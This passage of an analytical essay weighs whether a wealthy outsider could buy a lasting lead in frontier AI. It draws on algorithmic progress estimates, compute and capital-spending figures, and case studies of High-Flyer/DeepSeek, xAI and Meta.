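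*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which better algorithms raise capability only until they reach a limit set by the available compute. Suppose algorithmic quality and compute are measured on the same scale, and compute stands at 100. Raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the owner gets more hardware. The usual formula for effective compute has no such limit, so a brilliant algorithm can make up for any shortage of hardware.

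Reality is probably somewhere in between. This evidence makes a jump by a small fund look less likely and a jump by a company like Google more likely, at least while AI is built from large language models. Byrnes could reply that a brain-like method would scale differently, which experiments on transformers can't disprove.

### A jump in a theorem

Mathematics had a clear jump in 1969. Most of the computing in a modern AI system goes into multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. That year, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A programmer can split each large matrix into four blocks, treat each block as a single number, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight,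 so the number of steps grows as n^2.81.

Mathematicians spent decades lowering that exponent. The records listed in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) include 2.371339, published in 2025, and 2.371177, published in 2026. Then OpenAI's AI-generated proofs brought the exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can go lower (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

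In this jump, the exponent fell by about 0.12. By AI Impacts' method, that is 16 years of progress at the average pace since 1969, or about 750 years at the pace between the last two records.

On either measure, AI systems gained almost nothing in speed. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger without limit, but it leaves out the constant that multiplies that number. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than n³, so a constant above 1,000 would cancel the gain. Pass calls the constants "enormous" and the algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that is faster only on inputs too large for anyone to use. OpenAI's original argument for 9/4 didn't construct an algorithm, and Pass supplied an explicit one four weeks later. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

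A secret method that did real matrix multiplication with a tenth of the compute, however, would be worth nearly as much as having ten times the compute. The new lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that multiplying 10,000-row matrices takes at least half a billion multiplications or divisions, and the ordinary method uses a trillion multiplications. But the method would also have to suit existing chips, which spend a lot of their time moving data. The theorem is much better evidence of what OpenAI's systems can already do than of any advantage OpenAI will get from it.

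### The chance of a two-year jump

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden algorithmic jump before AI could fully automate AI research. The jump would be worth at least two years of overall AI progress, perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He estimated about a 20% chance of such a jump before AI became vastly superhuman. He also said that people in AI safety tend to underrate the possibility.

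He was much more sceptical that a small team could make such a jump. He gave about a 3% chance that one with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He treated the huge investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual progress, roughly doubling its odds. These are one informed person's judgements, and he warned that the 3% estimate wasn't very stable.

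Comparing Greenblatt's 10% estimate with the earlier model requires knowing the period it covers. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. If he had similar dates in mind when he replied to Byrnes in 2025, his estimate is about 2% a year, or one such jump every fifty years.

The transformer suggests a higher rate. It was a jump of nearly two years, and the only one that stands out in the eleven years that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers. That would be about one a decade, close to the invented rate. But one case is weak evidence for any rate, and a 77-fold gain is much smaller than the 400-fold one Greenblatt described. This rate and the earlier one both fall between the model's low rate of one jump a century and its middle rate of one a decade. Nothing in this evidence supports the high rate of one a year.

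If a group's chance of making a jump is proportional to its share of research, Greenblatt's 10% estimate implies a chance of about 2.6% for a company with a quarter of the field's research and 0.2% for a fund with a fiftieth. The gap between the company and the fund may be wider, because the largest gains so far have needed large amounts of compute. Past rates may also understate the chance of a jump in the next few years. Greenblatt thinks that more compute, more researchers and AI systems doing some of the research all make a sudden jump more plausible.

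## How much of a lead money can buy

How much of a lead a developer can buy depends partly on whether compute or ideas matter more for getting ahead. Two publications from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions. In February, a study of 809 language models concluded that compute drives progress at the frontier. In December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms had mattered more.

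### Scores, compute and "secret sauce"

The February study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, covers models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Three researchers at MIT collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, along with its training compute, release date and developer. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute such models use while they reason. They then fitted this equation:

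log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. A model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69% with ten times the compute. The period effect reflects methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", reflects what one company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to one model.

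Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for the last nine months is 0.69, so shared methods had made compute about 7.5 times as effective as in the first year. The compute behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same time. The researchers concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that a firm is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

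They also found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. That is the widest gap in the data, between Nvidia and a group of small developers, and not the leader's margin over the next firm. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft, which came a close second, had the best model. The study's coefficients put the companies with stronger models much closer together:

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers |
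|---|---|
| xAI | 13-fold |
| OpenAI | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 9-fold |
| Google | 6-fold |
| Meta | 5-fold |

At 20-fold growth a year, a 61-fold margin would be a lead of more than 16 months. The gap between xAI and Anthropic is about 1.5-fold, or less than two months, and may be noise, because one standard error multiplies or divides the estimate for each of the top three by seven to nine.

Models from the same company differed more than this. After allowing for compute and release date, the researchers found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of a developer's range. Some of that gap comes from specialisation, since a model built for programming may do badly on academic questions. But it also suggests that a company can't be sure what it will get by paying for another training run.

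The study's main result is also weaker evidence about leads than it seems. If every top developer increased its compute 5,000-fold, the increase would explain most of their progress but not why some were ahead of others.

### How much of the result rests on guesses

The researchers calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Companies such as OpenAI keep both numbers secret, so for 16 proprietary models the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they admit are very uncertain. One of the 16 is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used the most training compute in their data, an estimated 4 × 10^27 operations.

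The LifeArchitect figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. It is four times the highest estimate for any model in the training compute database kept by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. According to Our World in Data, that estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out 19 months after GPT-4.5. Epoch has no estimate for about half of the notable models it lists, so it may have missed a bigger one. But to reach the LifeArchitect figure with Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their full speed, OpenAI would have needed more than 600,000 of them for six months, several times as many as the largest publicly known cluster of the time contained.

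The study's starting point is also odd. It measures growth from Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. GPT-4 was much more capable and had used about 25 times as much compute. Measured from GPT-4, even the LifeArchitect figure gives 200-fold growth rather than 5,000-fold.

Errors like these matter because a test score reflects compute and efficiency multiplied together. Anyone who overestimates a model's compute will underestimate its developer's efficiency by the same factor. Here is the study's breakdown of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, next to a version in which GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute:

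| Source of the change in log-odds | As published | With a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the two models | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Total (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published version, the score should have improved more with added compute than it did. The −1.3 makes up the difference, which amounts to treating GPT-4.5 as about 44 times less efficient than expected. OpenAI may have used its compute badly, but an inflated estimate would produce the same pattern.

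The researchers checked their result by dropping all 16 models, and found that compute was still the main source of progress. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. This check also has problems, because the parts of the published breakdown add up to 1.2, while the stated total is 2.5 and the scores imply 1.8.

The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also looks wrong. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and the study's figure matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion. Counting only the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about four times as many as for Llama 2 70B. More compute would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement. This correction is rough, because new figures for this and similar models would change the whole regression. They would probably also make DeepSeek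 look far more than 2.3 times as efficient as small developers.

The study is decent evidence that developers differ in efficiency. It is weak evidence that compute produced nearly all the progress at the frontier.

### Better models from similar pretraining

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That was far less compute than outsiders had assumed, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Kaplan attributes the growth in capability mainly to algorithmic progress.

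Kaplan's statement is about models from 2026, and the MIT data ends in March 2025. But if outsiders made the same mistake about earlier Claude models, the regression understates Anthropic's efficiency. If they overestimated its compute tenfold, Anthropic would have been nearly 90 times as efficient as small developers, instead of 9 times.

The scores that Kaplan published show what the MIT researchers missed by leaving out reasoning models. They come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists them alongside the losses:

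| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. Among the OpenAI models listed, GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining by a clear margin, but o3 beat it by 12 points with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. When the MIT researchers added ten reasoning models to their data, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so these gains didn't come from ideas alone.

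There are reasons to be cautious about Kaplan's claim. It covers "most" of the models Anthropic released in 2026, which may not include the largest. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its peers but admitted that it couldn't see their data.

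Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. But he thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run larger than 10^26 operations. If so, a large budget would help mainly by paying for more experiments, and the size of the final run would be a poor measure of who was ahead.

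### What a year of better methods is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how fast methods improve without relying on one test. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, and fitted a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half marks. They then assumed that:

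capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models within a generation of Meta's Llama family share the same methods, so k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

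The answer depends heavily on k, which relates compute to capability. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for most of the progress. The estimated gains from better methods are 5-fold and 4-fold a year for the first two Llama generations but 20-fold for the third, and the full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. These estimates also rely on the assumption that methods help equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that this is often untrue.

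Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If methods improve 6-fold a year, they account for about 55% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their share is zero at the low end of the range and 73% at the high end. Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated is therefore plausible for the field as a whole, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

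The MIT study estimates shared progress at 7.5-fold in about 20 months, or 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, with ordinary growth in compute, methods would account for nearly half of the progress. The study attributes 80% to 90% to compute largely because it estimates that compute grew 5,000-fold in the same 20 months, and that figure rests on a guess about GPT-4.5 and a weak starting point.

A newcomer can get some of these gains for free. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times in six years. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that new designs were valuable mainly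 because they made enormous training runs possible.

### What the largest companies spend

Amazon expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion. Some of that money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the companies rent out much of their computing capacity to customers.

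No company on this list is far ahead of the next. If capital spending turned directly into compute, Amazon's 10% advantage over Alphabet would put it about 12 days ahead at 20-fold growth a year. A one-year lead over a rival that spends $200 billion would cost $4 trillion, and a two-year lead $80 trillion, more than twice what the United States produces in a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list, yet they train some of the world's strongest models on hardware they largely rent, some of it from competitors. Owning the most hardware has not been enough to give a company the lead.

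### Training runs and the experiments behind them

A single frontier training run costs much less than these budgets suggest. If a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour each and runs them at 40% of full speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. The 9.4 × 10^26 operations that Epoch estimates for GPT-6 Astra would cost $1.3 billion. Newer chips would probably lower both costs and a shortage could raise them, but many billionaires could afford one run either way.

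Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs for its products. A newcomer that paid only for a final training run would need to know in advance which methods to use.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of what such spending buys, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

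speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Neither input is much use without the other. The formula gives these speeds for a developer compared with a typical rival:

| Research compute | Research labour | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the rival's | the same | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | the same | 2.8 times |
| 10 times | a tenth | 0.8 times |
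| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

In the best case for money, a developer with ten times the compute for experiments and equally good staff would make about 34 months of software progress in a year. If it kept everything secret, methods normally improve 6-fold a year and overall growth is 20-fold a year, it would end the year about 13 months ahead, on top of any lead from larger training runs. But the formula ignores that this developer would use up the easy ideas sooner than its rivals. A rich newcomer with ten times the compute but a tenth of the effective research labour would fall behind.

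### Fortunes in shares and fortunes in cash

The largest personal fortunes look big enough to compete with company budgets, but they can grow without giving their owners more money to spend on chips. Forbes estimated that Elon Musk became the first person worth $500 billion in October 2025, and that his fortune had reached $749 billion by late December. The increase came mostly from a higher valuation of his rocket company, SpaceX, and a court ruling that restored his share options in the carmaker Tesla, neither of which gave him cash.

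Turning shares into cash is expensive. Suppose an owner sold $749 billion of shares, the sales pushed the average price down by 30%, and taxes took 24% of the proceeds. About $400 billion would remain, or two years of Alphabet's capital spending, and the owner would have given up control of the companies. Borrowing against the shares avoids the sale, but lenders want more collateral when share prices fall. A fortune in technology shares would probably shrink when investors lost confidence in AI, which is also when it would be hardest to raise money elsewhere for a long, unprofitable AI project.

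A company's market value isn't cash either, but the company can keep spending when that value falls. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing its results in October 2026, but kept its plan to invest up to $205 billion that year. Alphabet could do this because it pays for data centres out of revenue and, increasingly, debt. A shareholder who had planned to sell Alphabet shares to fund a rival project would have had less money to spend.

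| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One training run of 10^26 operations | $0.14 billion |
| One training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 | $5 billion |
| Medallion's trading profits over 31 years | $104 billion |
| Alphabet's capital spending in 2026 | $200 billion |
| Capital spending by all four companies in 2026 | $730 billion |
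| Musk's fortune in December 2025, mostly in shares | $749 billion |

Renaissance, the most successful quant fund in history, earned about half as much in 31 years as Alphabet plans to invest in a single year. Its profits averaged more than $3 billion a year in cash, enough to pay for a large training run and many experiments every year. A fund like this could therefore afford to test a promising idea at close to full scale, but its profit for a whole year would be less than Alphabet plans to invest in a month.

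### Chips, power and people

Even an owner with cash may not be able to spend it quickly. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. When suppliers can't make more chips, extra money mostly raises the price. If a newcomer added $100 billion to the $730 billion that the four companies are spending, and the supply of hardware stayed fixed, prices would rise by about 14%. The newcomer would get 12% of the hardware, and Alphabet would get 24%.

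Suppliers also sell much of their output in advance. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that the cost of frontier AI favours firms that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. A newcomer has to wait or pay another buyer to give up its place. But Alphabet will owe the money it has committed even if a better method makes some of the hardware unnecessary.

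Electricity can take longer to get than chips. Marciniak describes how Ireland's energy regulator changed its rules for connecting data centres because demand was growing so fast, and how a shortage of grid capacity in London has delayed new housing. When the compute for leading models grows 4.3-fold a year, a cluster planned to be four times as big as any rival's will be only average if it opens a year late.

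The shortage of experienced researchers limits a buyer more than their pay does. Hiring a hundred at $100 million each would cost $10 billion, about 5% of Alphabet's yearly capital spending. But few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them already work for a rival. A newly hired team also needs time to rebuild the software and working habits it had at its old employer, and it can't legally take that employer's code or data. Another bidder can later hire the same people away and gain the same expertise.

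### Methods that nobody sells

Developers guard what they have learned because it would help their competitors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has other motives for secrecy, so this doesn't show how much the information is worth, but an outsider couldn't simply buy it at any price.

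Recent changes in which company leads suggest that such knowledge can matter more than a budget. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread of comments begun that year, compares how fast each company's best models have improved. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and it took the lead. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and it passed OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year or so earlier. Many people instead credit AI systems that help Anthropic's staff write code.

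The data is too sparse to show which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist's is, Anthropic had billions of dollars and some of the best researchers in the field, yet still needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method whose results OpenAI had already shown publicly.

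## What happened when rich entrants tried

Outsiders have been able to watch five organisations with very rich backers try to build frontier AI: the Chinese quant fund High-Flyer, Elon Musk's company xAI, Meta, Google, and a small laboratory called Safe Superintelligence. The first four got near the frontier. xAI and Google have each had the best public model for a few weeks or months at a time, but none of the five is known to have a large lead today.

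### A quant fund buys ten thousand chips

High-Flyer is the closest anyone has come to testing the Simons example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wrote the preface to the Chinese edition of Gregory Zuckerman's book about Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, according to MoneyWeek's *Deepseek's Liang Wenfeng*. Liang studied electronic engineering, started trading shares with two university classmates in 2008 and founded High-Flyer with them in 2015. According to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral reprinted, the fund began using machine learning in 2016 and managed more than 90 billion yuan, or about $14 billion, by 2021. Renaissance had hired language researchers to predict prices, while High-Flyer used money from its trading to build language models.

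The fund bought its hardware years before it had a large language model to train. Liang told 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that its stock of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most developers use to train AI) grew from 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 in 2021. The first big cluster, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, or $29 million. Firefly II had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan, or $155 million. By 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and most of those besides the fund were large technology firms.

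Liang said a few GPUs would have been enough for pure investing, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared it to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and have people eager to play it. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) quotes a business partner who hadn't taken the plan seriously and thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build a cluster of that size.

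An owner who doesn't have to justify a purchase can make it early, which mattered a lot for High-Flyer. It got A100s before some of China's cloud companies did, because the cloud companies' customers had little need for large training clusters until 2022. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of such chips to China, and after that even a much richer Chinese rival could not legally have bought the same cluster.

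High-Flyer wasn't especially rich. Its funds lost money in late 2021, and it apologised to investors and stopped taking new money. By January 2025 it managed only about 60 billion yuan, which belonged to investors, so the firm could not spend it on AI. Bloomberg's estimate of Liang's stake implies that the whole management firm was worth about $140 million, less than Firefly II had cost. That valuation is probably too low, but Liang had a far smaller fortune than Simons or Musk.

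### Why Liang didn't expect a crushing lead

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would work on AGI, and it set up DeepSeek the next month. In his interview that May, Liang said he probably couldn't give a commercial reason for doing so, because basic research earns a poor return. He wanted to test some conjectures, including that human thinking may be a process in language, in which case AGI might come out of a language model. Venture capitalists were reluctant to fund this because they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their shares. High-Flyer paid for it from its research budget instead, which is the role a private fortune plays in the insight argument.

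Liang also ignored the usual advice about whom to hire. High-Flyer filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university, and he planned to do the same at DeepSeek. He thought experience could be an obstacle, because an experienced person will say at once how to do something, while a beginner has to work out what suits the situation. DeepSeek's later success is decent evidence that a newcomer doesn't need many of the few hundred people who have already trained frontier models, although its staff could learn from what those people had published.

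Liang told Yu that neither big companies nor startups would find it easy to quickly establish "a technical advantage to crush rivals", because OpenAI had shown the way and everyone was building on published papers and code. He correctly predicted that both would have their own large language models by the following year. He said copying was cheap and might take only a few training runs, while research cost more because it needed many experiments and better people.

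Newcomers have a motive to say that nobody can stay ahead, but Liang still said so once DeepSeek had discoveries of its own to protect. In July 2024 he said that keeping DeepSeek's methods closed wouldn't stop competitors from catching up, and that the company's real advantage was its team's growing know-how. DeepSeek kept publishing its methods and releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Unlike Renaissance in the Simons example, it didn't keep its discoveries secret, so nobody knows how long secrecy would have protected its advantage.

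### The $6 million model

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to its technical report. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about eight weeks.

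According to the report, this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out staff pay and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $60 million at perhaps $30,000 each. Firefly II alone had cost nearly 28 times as much as the V3 run.

Many people nevertheless took DeepSeek's $6 million figure as the price of catching up with OpenAI. *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025) put that figure at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's next model, and noted that some experts thought it was exaggerated or false. The chip analyst Dylan Patel suspected that DeepSeek needed at least 50,000 H100s for its work. Those would have cost about $1.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the money High-Flyer was then managing for investors. So either DeepSeek had another source of money or chips, or Patel's guess was too high.

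The training run is easier to believe because outsiders can check the arithmetic. The chips could have done V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations in eight weeks at about a third of their full speed, which is a normal rate.

V3 was also close to the general trend. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, had taken roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold a year, which is at the low end of the usual estimates, matching GPT-4 after 21 months would take a seventh of the compute. V3 used a sixth and was a better model, so DeepSeek beat that slow trend. But if efficiency rises 6-fold a year, the expected saving would be 23-fold, and V3's performance looks good but not astonishing. DeepSeek probably didn't have a secret technique worth years of progress.

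On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, because investors wondered whether AI needed so many expensive chips. DeepSeek had taken 20 months to get near the frontier, or more than five years counting from when High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019. It led on price and among models that anyone could download, but it still didn't have the best model overall.

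### DeepSeek needs outside money

By late 2026 DeepSeek looked further behind. On October 27 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No downloadable model scored higher than V4.1 Flash, but Anthropic's low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46, though Moonshot hadn't yet released the model's parameters.

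The comparison is a little unfair, because DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash to be cheap to run. *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (宋, 2026) reports that the model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one.

High-Flyer's money was also no longer enough for DeepSeek. DeepSeek completed its first financing round in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion, with money from Liang, the internet company Tencent and others, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). In October it raised about $15 billion more, after increasing its target twice, according to Gonzalez's *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (2026). TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* puts the second round at 105.5 billion yuan and names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the main investors.

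The two rounds total about 150 billion yuan, or 125 times what High-Flyer paid for both Firefly clusters. Medallion would need nearly seven years at its average profit to earn as much. DeepSeek wants to spend most of the new money on computing power, and it is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Yet the $15 billion from the second round equals about four weeks of Alphabet's capital spending.

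A quant fund's profits and an inexperienced staff were enough to get DeepSeek within months of the frontier in early 2025, but the profits were not enough to pay for its later work. DeepSeek's funding rounds support James Miller's argument that a promising rival can raise money. Investors who had little interest in 2023 put in billions once the company had results and about $1 billion a year in revenue.

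### Musk's fast data centre

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He announced xAI in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out. xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024, so even the richest person in the world relied heavily on other people's money. His wealth and reputation must have made that money easier to raise.

xAI's main advantage was speed. By its own account, it turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, then doubled the number of chips in another 92. It didn't wait for the full grid connection, but ran gas turbines on the site. If a rival would have needed a year for the first stage, xAI saved eight months. With training compute growing 4.3-fold a year, that is a 2.6-fold advantage, equal to about four months of progress at the illustrative rate of 20-fold a year. A rival that builds just as fast next time removes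 it.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 19 months after Musk announced the company. It went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place by late March. Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis's index in July, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it in August. A five-week lead corresponds to about a 33% advantage in effective compute.

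That is surprisingly small given how much compute xAI used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took more than 4 × 10^26 operations, roughly 140 times what DeepSeek used for V3. With equally good methods, xAI should have been about 20 months ahead of DeepSeek. Grok 3 was better than R1, which had come out four weeks earlier, but by far less than 20 months of progress. DeepSeek may have had much more efficient methods, or xAI may have gained less from its extra compute than the formula implies. The estimate for Grok 3 could also be wrong, as outside estimates for Claude were.

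xAI then fell behind and caught up again. It is now part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That was level with OpenAI's best and two points behind Anthropic's. It was also 23 points above Grok 4.3, so the company had needed to make up a lot of ground. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was just behind, at the same cost per task. On the harder October version, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Google took the sixth, which left every Grok model lower down.

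Of the five cases, xAI is the best evidence that one rich person can create a company that leads the field, though it is also good evidence that such a lead may last only weeks.

### Meta buys people as well as chips

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, so one person can decide how the company spends its money. By January 2025, according to the Bloomberg profile of Liang, Meta operated the equivalent of 600,000 H100s. This was about 190 times the computing power of High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, and 12 times that of the 50,000 H100s that Patel suspected DeepSeek of using. Meta used many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, not to train language models. Despite Meta's larger supply of chips, R1 was better than any model it had released, and its next model, Llama 4, disappointed many developers that April.

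Zuckerberg then started buying expertise, which brought Meta back near the frontier in 15 months. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, about ten months later. In September 2026 an improved version, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 on the index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

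By November Meta looked much worse. Its new model, Muse Wonder, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 65, the highest of 74 models on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Part of the change comes from the index. In the October version, 60% of the weight is on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. The change of version widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Meta seems to have lost ground in the same way. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full, Meta's stronger model, scored 56 on the earlier version, two points behind the leader. On the new version it scored no more than 50, the score that put Google sixth,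 while the leader scored 58. The tests with private answers are probably the better guide.

Muse Wonder is also much cheaper to run than Fable 5.2, at $6.95 a task compared with $26.54. But price doesn't explain the gap, as these scores from the new version show:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
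| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
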